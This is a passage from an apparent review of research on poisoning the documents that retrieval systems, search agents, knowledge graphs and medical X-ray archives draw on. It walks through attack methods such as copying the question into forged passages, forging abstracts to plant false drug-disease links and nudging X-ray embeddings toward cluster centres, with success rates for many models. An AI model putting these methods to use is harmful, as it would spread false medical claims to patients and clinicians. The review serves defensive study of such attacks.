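These results suggest that the attacks work best where genuine evidence is scarce. If someone forged an abstract about antibiotics and colds, the collection would already contain many trials and reviews with the opposite conclusion, as in the fullest version of the benchmark. For a new drug, it might contain one genuine trial or none. However, the passages added in the benchmark answered the questions directly, which real abstracts do less reliably.

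By the same reasoning, a longer context protects the answer only if the extra passages address the question. Current models can take in far more than five passages, but on the original Natural Questions, Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that most attacks stayed effective however many passages the system retrieved, because the additional ones were mostly irrelevant. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found much the same for CorruptRAG between 5 and 30 passages. In the fuller collections, a larger context brought in more poisoned passages but did not help most attacks, because it also brought in more correct ones.

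Zhang, Xin and colleagues also compared ten language models released by spring 2025, including GPT-4.1, Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every model was vulnerable on the original Natural Questions dataset. Claude resisted clearly better than the others, especially when the attacker wanted a particular false answer. Evidently the model's training matters as well as the corpus, though the benchmark cannot show which part of Claude's training made it more resistant.

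More elaborate RAG systems did not solve the problem either. Zou and colleagues tested Self-RAG, which decides when to use retrieved passages and critiques its own answers, and CRAG, which first grades the passages for quality. Black-box PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 73% to 87% of questions. Such systems mainly screen out irrelevant passages, which does not catch poisoned passages written to be relevant. FLARE, which searches only when the model seems to need it, did much better in the benchmark because it often skipped retrieval. Skipping retrieval helps with facts the model already has, but it would not help with a trial published last month.

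### Agents that run their own searches

Many current products let the model decide what to search for, which pages to open and when to stop. Zou and colleagues tested their black-box attack on an early agent of this kind, which alternated between reasoning and searching. The attack succeeded on 72% of items from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS MARCO, well below the rates for a single fixed search.

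Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much newer test in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, responding to a televised investigation from March 2026. A consumer programme had invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and planted fake reviews and rankings online, and several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations.

Bi and colleagues recreated the situation offline with 72,039 real web pages and 154 invented brands, each with five poisoned pages. Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions. They saw only titles until they opened a page, and could search and read for up to ten rounds. The false claim came in three forms: a bare assertion, a mention inside a normal-looking guide or review, and a page with apparent corroboration such as ratings, certificates and test reports. The table shows, for five of the ten agents, how often they recommended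 the invented brand after coming across it.

| Agent's model | Bare assertion | Inside a guide or review | With apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 45.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7% | 59.3% | 69.4% |

The average rate across all ten agents rose from 43% for bare assertions to 51% for corroborated ones, though it did not rise for every model. The agents also became much worse at recognising the evidence as unreliable. Under the standard instructions, they looked for and found independent evidence about the invented brand in only about 2% of cases. An instruction to be cautious helped some models a great deal but hardly helped GPT-5.6-sol.

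These are the most recent figures from a direct test of false web pages, although Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. They are not comparable with PoisonedRAG's rates. They include only cases in which the agent had already encountered the brand, so they measure the generation condition, not how hard it is to get a page into the search results. They also count mild recommendations such as "worth considering". An invented brand has no genuine pages to contradict it, so the test is closer to the invented disease bixonimania than to the question about antibiotics and colds.

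Searching repeatedly helped. Bi and colleagues compared two of the agents, running on Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, with versions of the same models that made one search, received the full text of the top pages and then had to answer. The agents recommended the invented brands less often, even on questions for which both versions had seen the false pages. But they were not reliably better at identifying the bad evidence, so some of the improvement may come from reading more pages about real products. Reasoning before answering lowered the rate at which the models recommended invented brands, from 47.8% to 38.1% for Kimi-K3 and from 50.3% to 34.2% for Qwen3.8-27B, and both models also recognised the unreliable evidence more often.

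Deep-research agents run many searches and write a long report. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that on many common topics, including medical ones, these agents keep returning to the same pages on sites like Reddit and Wikipedia. An attacker who gets text onto those pages therefore doesn't need to know how the user phrased the question or what the agent searched for. When the researchers simulated poisoning an entire Reddit forum, the agents' reports cited the poisoned content in 30% to 53% of cases, although it made up only 0.5% to 4% of what the agents retrieved.

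A citation is weaker evidence than a changed answer, because a report can cite a claim to dispute it. The result still undermines the assumption that an attacker must predict the exact question. The attacker also has much less work to do to make the text rank well. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that text added to an established page gets that page's search ranking and credibility.

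Repeated searching could also make poisoning more harmful. *FORGE* (2026) observes that earlier attacks were designed on the assumption that a poisoned passage does not affect later searches. In a deep-research agent, a false document that arrives early can change the research plan, and the new searches may then retrieve more poisoned documents. For example, if a false document says that antibiotics work against colds, an agent writing a report on cold treatments might search next for the best antibiotic and the right dose. Those searches would take the false claim for granted, and would be less likely to return the trials that contradict it.

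## Poisoning experiments on medical collections

Most experiments with PoisonedRAG and its successors use trivia questions, such as who wrote a musical. Poisoning could work differently on medical collections, because their passages share a technical vocabulary and some drugs and diseases have very little literature. Researchers have run poisoning experiments on medical libraries, health web pages, a graph of drugs and diseases, and systems that compare X-rays. The X-ray experiments measured whether a model's answers got worse. The others measured how high a false document, or the drug it promotes, ranked. A later study also gave the false health pages to language models and checked their answers.

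### Copied questions in medical libraries

Xian and colleagues ran the broadest test of medical retrieval, using poisoned passages that begin with a copy of the question. They tested 225 combinations of three collections, three retrievers, five sets of questions and five kinds of inserted text. The collections were the medical textbooks from MedRAG, a clinical reference called StatPearls (about 301,000 snippets) and the sample of about 2 million PubMed abstracts. The retrievers were Contriever, MedCPT and SPECTER, which specialises in scientific papers. An attack succeeded if the poisoned passage ranked first or second for that question.

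For the question of whether antibiotics shorten a cold, such a passage might contain the question followed by the email address of a student named Bob. Other inserted texts were invented diagnoses and false trivia, including a claim that the Dutch wear purple on their national holiday. Most of this text had nothing to do with the question. The success rates therefore measure how reliably a copied question carries other text to the top of the results, not how often a model would then give a wrong medical answer. A model that received Bob's email address would probably ignore it.

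The table gives the lowest and highest success rates for each set of questions, across all three collections and all five kinds of inserted text.

| Question set | Average question length | MedCPT | SPECTER | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 177 tokens | 98–99% | 95–100% | 99–100% |
| MMLU, medical part | 63 tokens | 71–85% | 69–95% | 80–84% |
| MedMCQA | 26 tokens | 68–83% | 63–92% | 61–68% |
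| PubMedQA | 24 tokens | 89–99% | 78–98% | 71–84% |
| BioASQ | 17 tokens | 81–99% | 80–98% | 58–64% |

Requiring the poisoned document to rank first, rather than in the top two, lowered these rates by only a few points. MedCPT, a retriever built for medicine, was no safer than Contriever, a general one, and had higher rates on three of the five sets. This is somewhat surprising because MedCPT's genuine matches lie closer to the question and should be harder to outrank.

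MedQA questions describe a patient at length, so the copied question makes up most of the passage, and a sentence or two about something else hardly changes the passage's embedding. Question length can't explain the high rates on PubMedQA, although Xian and colleagues say it does. They describe PubMedQA questions as significantly longer than others, but by their own count these questions average 24 tokens, fewer than those in MMLU or MedMCQA. The high rates may instead come from the specialised wording of questions taken from research papers.

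They also conclude that the attack works about equally well in every collection, but their numbers support this less well than it seems. Of the 75 success rates for PubMed, 47 match the corresponding StatPearls rates to two decimal places. These matches include 42 of the 50 rates for MedCPT and Contriever, but only 5 of the 25 for SPECTER. Two collections with different texts, one almost seven times as large as the other, are unlikely to produce so many exact matches. A copying error in the table is one possible explanation.

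The comparison between the textbooks and StatPearls doesn't have this problem, and the choice of collection did make some difference there. MedCPT's average rate was 5 to 9 points lower in StatPearls, the larger of the two, on four of the five question sets. A larger collection is more likely to contain a passage that closely matches the question, which makes the poisoned passage less likely to be retrieved.

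Xian and colleagues then had GPT-4 reword the users' questions so that they no longer matched the wording in the poisoned passages. They tried this only with the textbooks and three of the question sets, leaving out MedMCQA and BioASQ, the two sets on which Contriever had retrieved the fewest poisoned passages before the rewording. The success rate was at least 80% in 32 of 45 combinations. All 13 lower rates were for MMLU questions, where MedCPT's average fell from 82% to 65%.

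On PubMedQA, GPT-4's rewording raised Contriever's rates from 80–84% to 92–98%. A mismatch between the user's wording and the attacker's should not help the attacker, so the reworded versions must have differed from the originals in some other way, perhaps by being longer. If so, the test mixes two effects, and not knowing the exact wording could reduce the attacker's success more than these results suggest.

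A similar doubt applies to an experiment with 100 questions that GPT-4 based on MedMCQA and wrote to resemble what doctors might ask. With Contriever and the PubMed sample, the attack succeeded about 92% of the time on these questions, but only 61% to 66% of the time on the real MedMCQA questions. The synthetic questions were evidently much easier to attack, and no one has compared either set with questions that doctors actually type.

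### False health pages against helpful ones

A forged abstract competes with genuine documents on the same question. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this competition with health advice in *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*. They used questions and web pages from the Health Misinformation tracks of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. The 2020 questions are about treatments for Covid-19, such as whether vitamin D can cure it. The 2021 questions, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy, cover other conditions.

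These collections are unusual because human assessors judged whether each page was correct and credible as well as relevant. Bigdeli and colleagues kept the 49 questions that had at least one helpful page, which is right about the treatment, and one harmful page, which is wrong about it, with up to ten of each per question. They then used GPT-4o to produce false documents by six methods, each yielding one document per helpful page. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues later gave the same documents to language models. Their paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), reports 193 documents per method for the Covid-19 questions and 229 for the rest, which makes 2,532 in total.

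Four models ranked each false document against the helpful pages for its question. Two were rerankers, MonoBERT and MonoT5, and two were embedding models from OpenAI. If the question q has n helpful pages d₁ to dₙ, the score of a false document d̃ is

(1/n) Σᵢ 𝟙[ R(q,d̃) > R(q,dᵢ) ]

where R is the relevance that the ranking model assigns. The formula gives the share of helpful pages that rank below the false document, and the researchers averaged it over all documents made by the same method.

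| What GPT-4o worked from | Helpful pages outranked |
|---|---|
| The question and the false position only | Up to 99.2% |
| Harmful pages about other questions | Up to 97.2%, and about 90% on average |
| Harmful pages about the same question | Similar to the two above |
| A helpful page, with its claims reversed | 59–72% |
| A harmful page, rewritten or paraphrased | Often below 50% |

If truth has little effect on a ranker's scores, a page with its claims reversed should tie with its original and beat about half of the other helpful pages. The measured rates are close to this but somewhat higher, possibly because GPT-4o also made the text more direct when it reversed the claims.

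Documents that GPT-4o wrote for the question did much better, probably because they address nothing else. The genuine pages are news stories and websites, and many presumably mention the treatment in passing or after a long introduction. When it wrote from scratch, GPT-4o was also given the exact query that the ranking models received, which was a few keywords plus a full sentence. A real attacker might not have that advantage.

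Rerankers offered no clear protection. The 97.2% in the table is for MonoT5, which is a reranker. Rerankers handle negation better than dense retrievers, but here the question was usually just whether a treatment works, and both "yes" and "no" are relevant answers.

Some of the documents that ranked highly did not make the false claim. GPT-4o judged that the documents based on harmful pages about other questions took the intended false position in 85.2% of cases for the 2021 questions, but only 67.9% for the Covid-19 questions. When a smaller model based on DeepSeek-R1 wrote the documents, the shares were 75.1% and 31.1%. That model's documents still outranked at least 93% of the helpful pages on every ranker, but most of its Covid-19 documents would not have helped an attacker because they did not take the false position. Nearly all of the documents that GPT-4o wrote from the question and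 the false position did argue for that position.

None of the experiments searched a whole collection. For each question, the rankers ordered only a small pool of pages, which Bigdeli and colleagues chose because assessors rated them highly, not because a search engine ranked them first. A full collection might contain other pages that outrank the false ones. The researchers define the attacker's goal as outranking every helpful page, but their main measure is the average share of helpful pages outranked. A document that outranks nine out of ten helpful pages scores 90% without reaching first place. A RAG system that passes on five or more passages would still include a document in second place.

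The figures are still more relevant to forged medical papers than the 225 combinations are, because they come from documents that state a false medical claim in ordinary prose and compete with true ones. However, the figures are for web pages. A forged abstract would compete with other abstracts that are about as short and focused, so writing it for the question would probably help it less.

### One forged abstract in a knowledge graph

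Some medical software uses a knowledge graph instead of retrieving text. A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between named things, such as a "treatment" link from a drug to a disease. Programs build these graphs from millions of abstracts, and drug researchers use them to look for new uses of existing drugs.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, tested whether a single forged abstract could change the recommendations drawn from a medical knowledge graph. They built the graph from 3,818,528 Medline abstracts, and it contained 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. Their attack, Scorpius, chooses a false link that would favor a certain drug and has ChatGPT write an abstract containing it. A smaller biomedical model then rewrites part of the abstract.

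An abstract affects the graph in two steps. First, an extraction program finds the names of drugs, diseases and genes in each sentence and infers from the grammar how they are related. If it recognises a relation between two names, the graph gains a link. A second program then gives every drug, disease, gene and type of link an embedding, and adjusts these embeddings until existing links score higher than made-up ones. In DistMult, one of the three scoring methods tested, the score for a drug u, a relation r and a disease v is

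score(u,r,v) = Σᵢ uᵢ rᵢ vᵢ

The program multiplies the three embeddings number by number and adds up the products to get a score. To find treatments for a disease, it ranks all the drugs by this score.

Both steps were easy to influence. When Yang, Xu and colleagues put one false link between a drug and a disease directly into the graph, the share of drugs that ranked in the top ten for the chosen disease rose from 1.9% to 64.3%, and the share that ranked first rose from 0.3% to 48.2%. To test the extraction step alone, they took genuine abstracts and swapped in the names of drugs and diseases that had no link in the graph. Each of the four extraction programs recorded a false link for at least 30% of the 2,000 pairs.

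The full attack, with one forged abstract added to the 3.8 million, moved 71.3% of drug-disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. The researchers also tested a filter that removes suspicious links before the ranking. The drugs still rose substantially when the filter was lenient or moderate. They rose much less when it was strict, but it then also removed many genuine links.

Promoting a drug for all diseases at once was harder. This requires links to the parts of the graph that many other links point to, and one abstract had much less effect. Of the ten drugs that rose the most, four reached the top ten after four false links.

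The 71.3% measures how drugs rank in a graph, not retrieval success, and a dense index might never return the same abstract for a question about the disease. In the published illustration, Scorpius appears to promote pregabalin, a drug for nerve pain and epilepsy, as a treatment for pterygia, which are growths on the surface of the eye. The forged abstract reports that pregabalin inhibits the protein elastin and reduces plaques in the arteries of mice. Elastin presumably lies near pterygia in the graph, so the false link brings the drug closer to the disease. A dense retriever would be unlikely to return an abstract about arteries in mice for a question about pterygia.

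A forged abstract adds one embedding to a dense index and leaves the others unchanged. In a knowledge graph, it adds a false link. When the operator next trains the model, that link changes the embeddings of the entities it connects and, through them, those of their neighbours. To undo this, the operator has to delete the abstract, remove the link and retrain the embeddings. A researcher who is shown only the resulting list of drugs may never see the abstract.

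The effect of scarcity does carry over. Rare and new drugs were more vulnerable than common ones, probably because training fits a drug's embedding to all of its links together. A false link is one of 201 influences on a drug with 200 genuine links, but one of two on a drug with a single genuine link. To simulate a new drug, Yang, Xu and colleagues deleted all of a drug's links, so the forged abstract provided the only evidence about it. Their main test used the 80 drugs mentioned most often in Medline, so the 71.3% may understate the risk for rare drugs.

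Scarce literature on a topic also helps the attacker in a dense index, but for a different reason. A forged abstract about an obscure drug has few genuine passages to compete with, as was the case for bixonimania.

The researchers also compared a graph built from a year of preprints on bioRxiv, a biology server, with a Medline graph cut down to the same 15,142 nodes (drugs, diseases and genes). The preprint graph was easier to poison at all three filter settings when the attack promoted a drug for one disease. The researchers attribute the difference to the higher quality of peer-reviewed papers.

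That explanation is doubtful because the ranking doesn't assess a paper's quality, and the forged abstracts had not passed peer review in either test. A simpler explanation is that the Medline graph probably had more links per node, since both graphs had the same number of nodes but Medline's links came from a far larger literature. This is also consistent with the finding that larger graphs were more resistant to poisoning. Peer review could still keep forged papers out in practice, but the experiment bypassed it by adding the abstracts directly.

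### X-rays with false reports

Medical systems can also retrieve images. Given a chest X-ray and a question about it, such a system searches an archive for similar X-rays and passes the best matches, with their written reports, to a model that can process images and text. The model uses the reports to help answer the question, so a false report attached to a similar image could mislead it.

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, simulated corpus poisoning on two archives of chest X-rays, IU X-ray and MIMIC-CXR. They assumed that the archives accept regular updates from users or automated feeds. Some of the poisoned entries had false text, some had synthetic X-rays, and some paired an image with a report that contradicted it. The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-Med 1.5, a medical model, and Qwen-VL, a general model, at a poisoning rate of 35%.

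| Setting | LLaVA-Med, IU X-ray | LLaVA-Med, MIMIC-CXR | Qwen-VL, IU X-ray | Qwen-VL, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75.5% | 75.8% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| Clean archive | 86.7% | 89.8% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| False images | 79.0% | 82.1% | 74.2% | 77.0% |
| False text | 74.6% | 76.3% | 70.2% | 72.8% |
| Both combined | 71.2% | 73.8% | 66.3% | 68.7% |

The combined attack lowered the models' accuracy by 15 to 17 percentage points, leaving them less accurate than they were without an archive. False text alone lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points, and false images alone by 8 or 9. At a poisoning rate of 15%, the combined attack did less harm, and both models still did better with the poisoned archive than without one.

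An outsider could not plausibly poison anywhere near 15% of a large archive, let alone 35%. Zuo and colleagues conclude that a single injected entry can steer a model's output, but their accuracy tables cannot support that because they start at a poisoning rate of 15%. Some of their other figures are hard to reconcile. In a separate test, poisoning one component of LLaVA-Med's system at 15% lowered its accuracy on IU X-ray to between 72.4% and 74.4%, yet they report a higher accuracy, 77.2%, for the combined attack at the same rate. The study is better evidence that models rely heavily on retrieved reports than of any particular level of risk.

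A more recent attack, M³Att, needs far fewer entries. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added 40 image-report pairs, which made up less than 1% of each collection. The attacker doesn't need to know what anyone will ask, but does need a sample of the collection.

The image and the report have separate jobs, like the two pieces of text in a PoisonedRAG passage. The system searches by comparing images, so the image gets the pair retrieved, and the report misleads the model. Because chest X-rays look much alike, their embeddings form a limited number of dense groups. The attacker sorts the sample into 40 groups, computes a central embedding μ for each and changes the pixels of a genuine image x so that its embedding moves towards that centre. The altered image x′ should maximise

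cos( f(x′), μ ), with no pixel changed by more than ε

where f is the image encoder and ε is small enough that the image looks the same to a person. An image at the centre of a group is close to many X-rays that the attacker has never seen. Zhong and colleagues used much the same idea for groups of questions, but pixels are easier to adjust gradually than tokens.

The false reports contain plausible errors, such as calling an acute finding chronic, because models tend to reject a report that plainly contradicts their medical training. The attack needed both the false reports and the altered images, since the models' accuracy recovered when the researchers restored the true reports or left the images unaltered.

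With CLIP, a widely used image retriever, a poisoned pair ranked first for 32.6% of IU X-ray queries and in the top five for 75.9%. In the tests of the models' answers, the retriever passed only its top match to the model. The next table shows the results for GPT-5 with another retriever, SigLIP. IU X-ray and MIMIC-CXR consist of questions about chest X-rays, and in the other three collections the task is to classify images of tissue. The scores are rescaled so that 0% is equivalent to guessing and 100% is perfect accuracy.

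| Test | No retrieval | Clean collection | Poisoned collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IU X-ray, yes or no | 88.3% | 91.8% | 91.0% |
| IU X-ray, multiple choice | 84.4% | 97.2% | 93.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR, yes or no | 61.3% | 77.8% | 71.7% |
| MIMIC-CXR, multiple choice | 74.7% | 81.0% | 73.0% |
| CRC100k, bowel tissue | 45.4% | 95.1% | 85.8% |
| MHIST, bowel polyps | 31.4% | 67.0% | 55.4% |
| PCam, breast cancer | 13.1% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

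The rescaling makes the losses look larger than they would as ordinary accuracy. On the yes-or-no questions from MIMIC-CXR, for example, GPT-5's accuracy fell from about 89% to about 86%. Across all models and tasks, Yang, Zheng and colleagues report an average loss of 8.78%. In all but one row of the table, GPT-5 still did better with the poisoned collection than without retrieval, so an operator who checked only overall accuracy might not suspect an attack.

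The harm was concentrated in cases where a poisoned pair ranked first. In those cases, GPT-5 scored 50.0% on the yes-or-no questions from MIMIC-CXR and 44.4% on the multiple-choice ones, well below its scores without retrieval. On CRC100k it scored 0%. Even if these cases were harder than average, that could hardly explain such a large difference.

On CRC100k, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o had exactly the same scores, 95.13% with the clean collection and 85.82% with the poisoned one, although their results differed on most other tests. The most likely reason is that both models simply repeated the label attached to the retrieved image. If so, their accuracy depended on whether that image was a good match and its label was true, and the results may reflect the retriever more than the models' ability to classify tissue.

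Other models lost similar amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 46.7% to 35.1% on the yes-or-no questions from MIMIC-CXR, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 51.1% to 44.6%. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may rely less on a single retrieved report. A system that retrieves several pairs would also give the model genuine reports to compare with the false one, though such a system would retrieve a poisoned pair more often.

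M³Att does not address how an attacker would get the 40 pairs into a collection. Hospitals rarely accept X-rays from strangers into their own archives, so the more likely targets are public or shared image collections that developers download. These collections would also give the attacker the sample that the method requires.

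## How language models answer from false health documents

A current language model can answer the question about antibiotics and colds correctly without retrieval, because its training data covered the subject many times. If a forged abstract in its context claims that antibiotics shorten colds, the abstract contradicts what the model learned in training, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. The invented disease bixonimania caused no such conflict at first, because no model had learned anything that contradicted the preprints about it.

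### Training against context

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured how often a false document wins. They asked six language models 1,294 questions, first alone and then with a document that contained an answer, which they had often changed to a false one. If r(q) is the model's answer to question q alone and r(q|c) is its answer with document c, the rate of interest is

Pr[ r(q|c) = the document's answer | c is wrong and r(q) is right ]

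When the document was wrong and the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 60.8% of the time, and Claude Opus, another 2024 model, did so 31.3% of the time. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, both models switched about 90% of the time. A model can therefore resist false documents better and still use true ones.

Whether models accepted a false answer depended partly on how plausible it was. The questions included 249 about drug doses, taken from a reference site for clinicians. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, while the site gives 30 mg. It accepted an altered document that gave 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Across the dataset, models adopted false values less often the further they were from the correct value. An abstract claiming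 that antibiotics shorten a cold by a day would probably mislead models more often than one claiming that they cure it within an hour.

The model was also less likely to adopt the document's answer when it was more confident in its own. For each 10-point rise in the probability it gave its own answer, the adoption rate fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Even at a probability of 100%, the model would still sometimes have adopted the document's answer.

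In a separate comparison, adding four more documents on similar subjects lowered GPT-4o's rate of adopting the false answer from 58.2% to 38.3%. Claude Opus's rate fell by only 5 percentage points, and the model also became less likely to accept a correct document.

### Choosing between two documents

When two documents contradict each other, something besides the model's training must determine which one its answer follows. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web paragraphs on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They gave a model one paragraph for each side and recorded which side its answer took. They paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones, in both orders, and defined its win rate as the share of these trials in which the answer took its side.

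Relevance to the question mattered more than style. Adding a line saying the text was about the question raised a paragraph's win rate considerably, while adding scientific references had a neutral or negative effect. This supports Zou and colleagues' suspicion that copying the question into a poisoned passage helps change the answer as well as get the passage retrieved. The models were instructed to use only the supplied text, so the experiment doesn't measure the influence of what they had learned in training.

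References inside a text are a weaker signal than a named source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, company or place, and measured how much the probability of each answer shifted when they attributed the tables to different sources. Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference, which is worrying because PoisonedRAG inserts five passages with the same false answer. Schuster and colleagues did not test scientific journals, and because the facts were fictional, the models could not check them against prior knowledge.

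### Forty-nine health questions

Amirshahi and colleagues ran the most direct test of false health documents, using the 22 Covid-19 questions and 27 general health questions from TREC. They gave six models a question with one document, either a real web page or a false document that GPT-4o had produced for the ranking experiments. The table shows how often the models' answers agreed with the medical consensus on the 27 general questions when these were worded neutrally.

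| Model | No document | Helpful page | Harmful page | Helpful page with claims reversed | Document invented from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 34.5% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 37.1% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 31.0% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% | 38.0% | 1.3% |
| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 30.6% | 2.2% |
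| Llama 3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 27.9% | 0.4% |

Without a document, the models' answers agreed with the consensus 63% to 89% of the time. A single harmful page lowered this to between 34% and 43% for all of them, so higher initial agreement gave little protection. With the invented documents, GPT-4.1's answers agreed with the consensus in only about 10 of 229 cases.

The same invented documents were also among the best at outranking helpful pages. Their narrow focus may help them both rank highly and mislead the model, since a real harmful page can hedge or mention evidence against its claim. A false document that easily meets the retrieval condition may therefore tend to meet the generation condition too.

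The real harmful pages misled GPT-4.1 less often after GPT-4o rewrote them. GPT-4.1's answers matched the consensus 60.7% of the time when it received a rewritten page, compared with 37.7% for the originals. GPT-4o may have toned down the claims, but the difference may also reflect the different numbers of documents per question in the two sets.

The experiment has only 27 questions, so each one accounts for 3.7 percentage points in the first column, and GPT-4.1 leads GPT-5 there by only two questions. The other columns cover 175 or 229 documents, but each question has several documents. The published margins of error appear to be calculated as if every document were independent, so they are probably too narrow.

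The researchers also gave the documents directly to the models, so the results measure only the generation condition. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged which side each answer took. A second model mostly agreed with its judgments (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82 for the general questions), but no human checked them. The measure also can't distinguish an answer that repeats a falsehood from one that takes no clear side.

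### Questions that assume an answer

Patients' questions often contain an assumption, so Amirshahi and colleagues also wrote two other versions of each question, one worded to suggest the true answer and one to suggest a false one. In the misleading version of a question about antibiotics and colds, for example, the user would say that a doctor told them antibiotics help, and ask how they work. The next table gives GPT-4.1's agreement with the consensus on the general questions.

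| Document | Question leans towards the truth | Neutral question | Question leans away from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Helpful page | 97.4% | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| Harmful page | 50.9% | 37.7% | 32.6% |
| Invented from scratch | 1.7% | 4.4% | 1.7% |

Without a document, GPT-4.1 answered six fewer of the 27 questions correctly when the wording was misleading. A helpful page offset most of that effect. The invented documents lowered agreement so much that the misleading wording could hardly lower it further.

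Wording did not affect every model in the same way, although Amirshahi and colleagues describe its effect as the same across models and datasets. Claude 3.5 Haiku did slightly better with misleading questions than with neutral ones when given a rewritten harmful page. The templates also mix two kinds of pressure. The misleading question cites a doctor who recommends the treatment when it doesn't work, but expresses the user's own doubt when it does. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of the doctor's authority from that of the assumption itself.

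An answer can also correct a false assumption and then go along with it. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tested models on 100 real patient questions that contained false assumptions, without supplying any documents. GPT-5 addressed the false assumption in 88% of its answers, but 73% of its answers still gave the information the patient had requested based on that assumption. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 78% and 60%. A grader that records only which side an answer takes could count many of these answers as correct.

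### Covid-19 and other subjects

False documents misled the models much less often on the Covid-19 questions than on the general questions. With neutral wording, GPT-4.1 agreed with the consensus 70.3% of the time after receiving a harmful page and 19.2% after receiving an invented document. For GPT-5, the figures were 80.2% and 31.1%. Without documents, both models scored 86.3%, about the same as on the general questions, so higher baseline accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference.

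Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers put extra effort into training their models to resist misinformation about the pandemic. The general questions include some that attracted far less public attention, such as whether duct tape removes warts. This explanation fits the finding in *ClashEval* that models are less likely to change answers they are confident in. A model could answer both sets of questions equally well but be more confident in its answers about Covid-19.

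The documents may explain part of the gap. Some of GPT-4o's Covid-19 documents did not make the intended false claim, but that cannot explain the results with real harmful pages or with documents invented from scratch. But the real pages on Covid-19 were news stories, which may have made their claims less directly than the web pages on other subjects. If most of the Covid-19 cures in the set did not work, a model could also do well by doubting all of them. If special training is the main reason, that is discouraging for medicine in general, because developers cannot give every drug and disease the attention they gave the pandemic.

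### True and false documents together

A RAG system normally gives the model several documents. In further tests with GPT-4.1, Amirshahi and colleagues paired one helpful page with one false document. On general questions that leaned towards the truth, agreement had been 1.7% with an invented document alone. Adding a helpful page raised it to 39.1% when that page came first and 45.0% when it came second.

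They conclude that helpful evidence can preserve a model's robustness. A helpful page did offset some of the invented document's effect, but with both documents GPT-4.1 was still much less accurate than without retrieval, when it agreed with the consensus on 92.5% of these questions.

They also conclude that document order hardly matters, and the margins of error for the two orders mostly overlap. But in all three comparisons they describe in detail, agreement was 6 to 8 points higher when the helpful page came second, so a small advantage for the last document is plausible.

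The mix of helpful and false passages mattered much more than their order. When eight of ten passages were helpful and two were false, GPT-4.1 agreed with the consensus on nearly every question. When eight came from invented documents and two were helpful, agreement fell to 4.35% on the general questions and 24.95% on the Covid-19 questions. These percentages match one question out of 23 and four out of 16, so some questions seem to be missing from this test. The larger group of passages always came first, but the paired tests suggest that position had little effect.

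The researchers also used a reranker to select the ten passages for each question from all the documents. More than 90% of the selected passages came from the generated documents, and agreement on neutral questions was 13.0% for general health and 24.9% for Covid-19. More than three-quarters of the documents in the pool were generated, a larger share than a real attacker could usually supply on a subject.

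In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) also found that extra passages help only if they answer the question. Their tests used older models and general-knowledge questions. They suspect that the number of false passages matters more than their share of the context, at least when the context is short.

*HealthContradict* (2025) makes larger medical tests of this kind possible, providing 920 health questions, each with two documents that contradict each other. It evaluated models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are much smaller than those behind the main commercial chatbots.

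### Newer models and a single false sentence

The largest test of 2026 models, *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), used single sentences instead of documents. It added a false sentence supporting one wrong option to each of 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. In a second version, every option had a supporting sentence, including a true one for the correct option. The table shows the accuracy of five of the 11 model configurations, and the share of originally correct answers that became wrong after the single false sentence was added.

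| Model | Question alone | One false sentence | A sentence for every option | Correct answers lost to one false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 81.3% | 53.0% | 85.0% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning | 75.6% | 47.5% | 81.6% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 83.5% | 29.9% | 82.1% | 65.0% |
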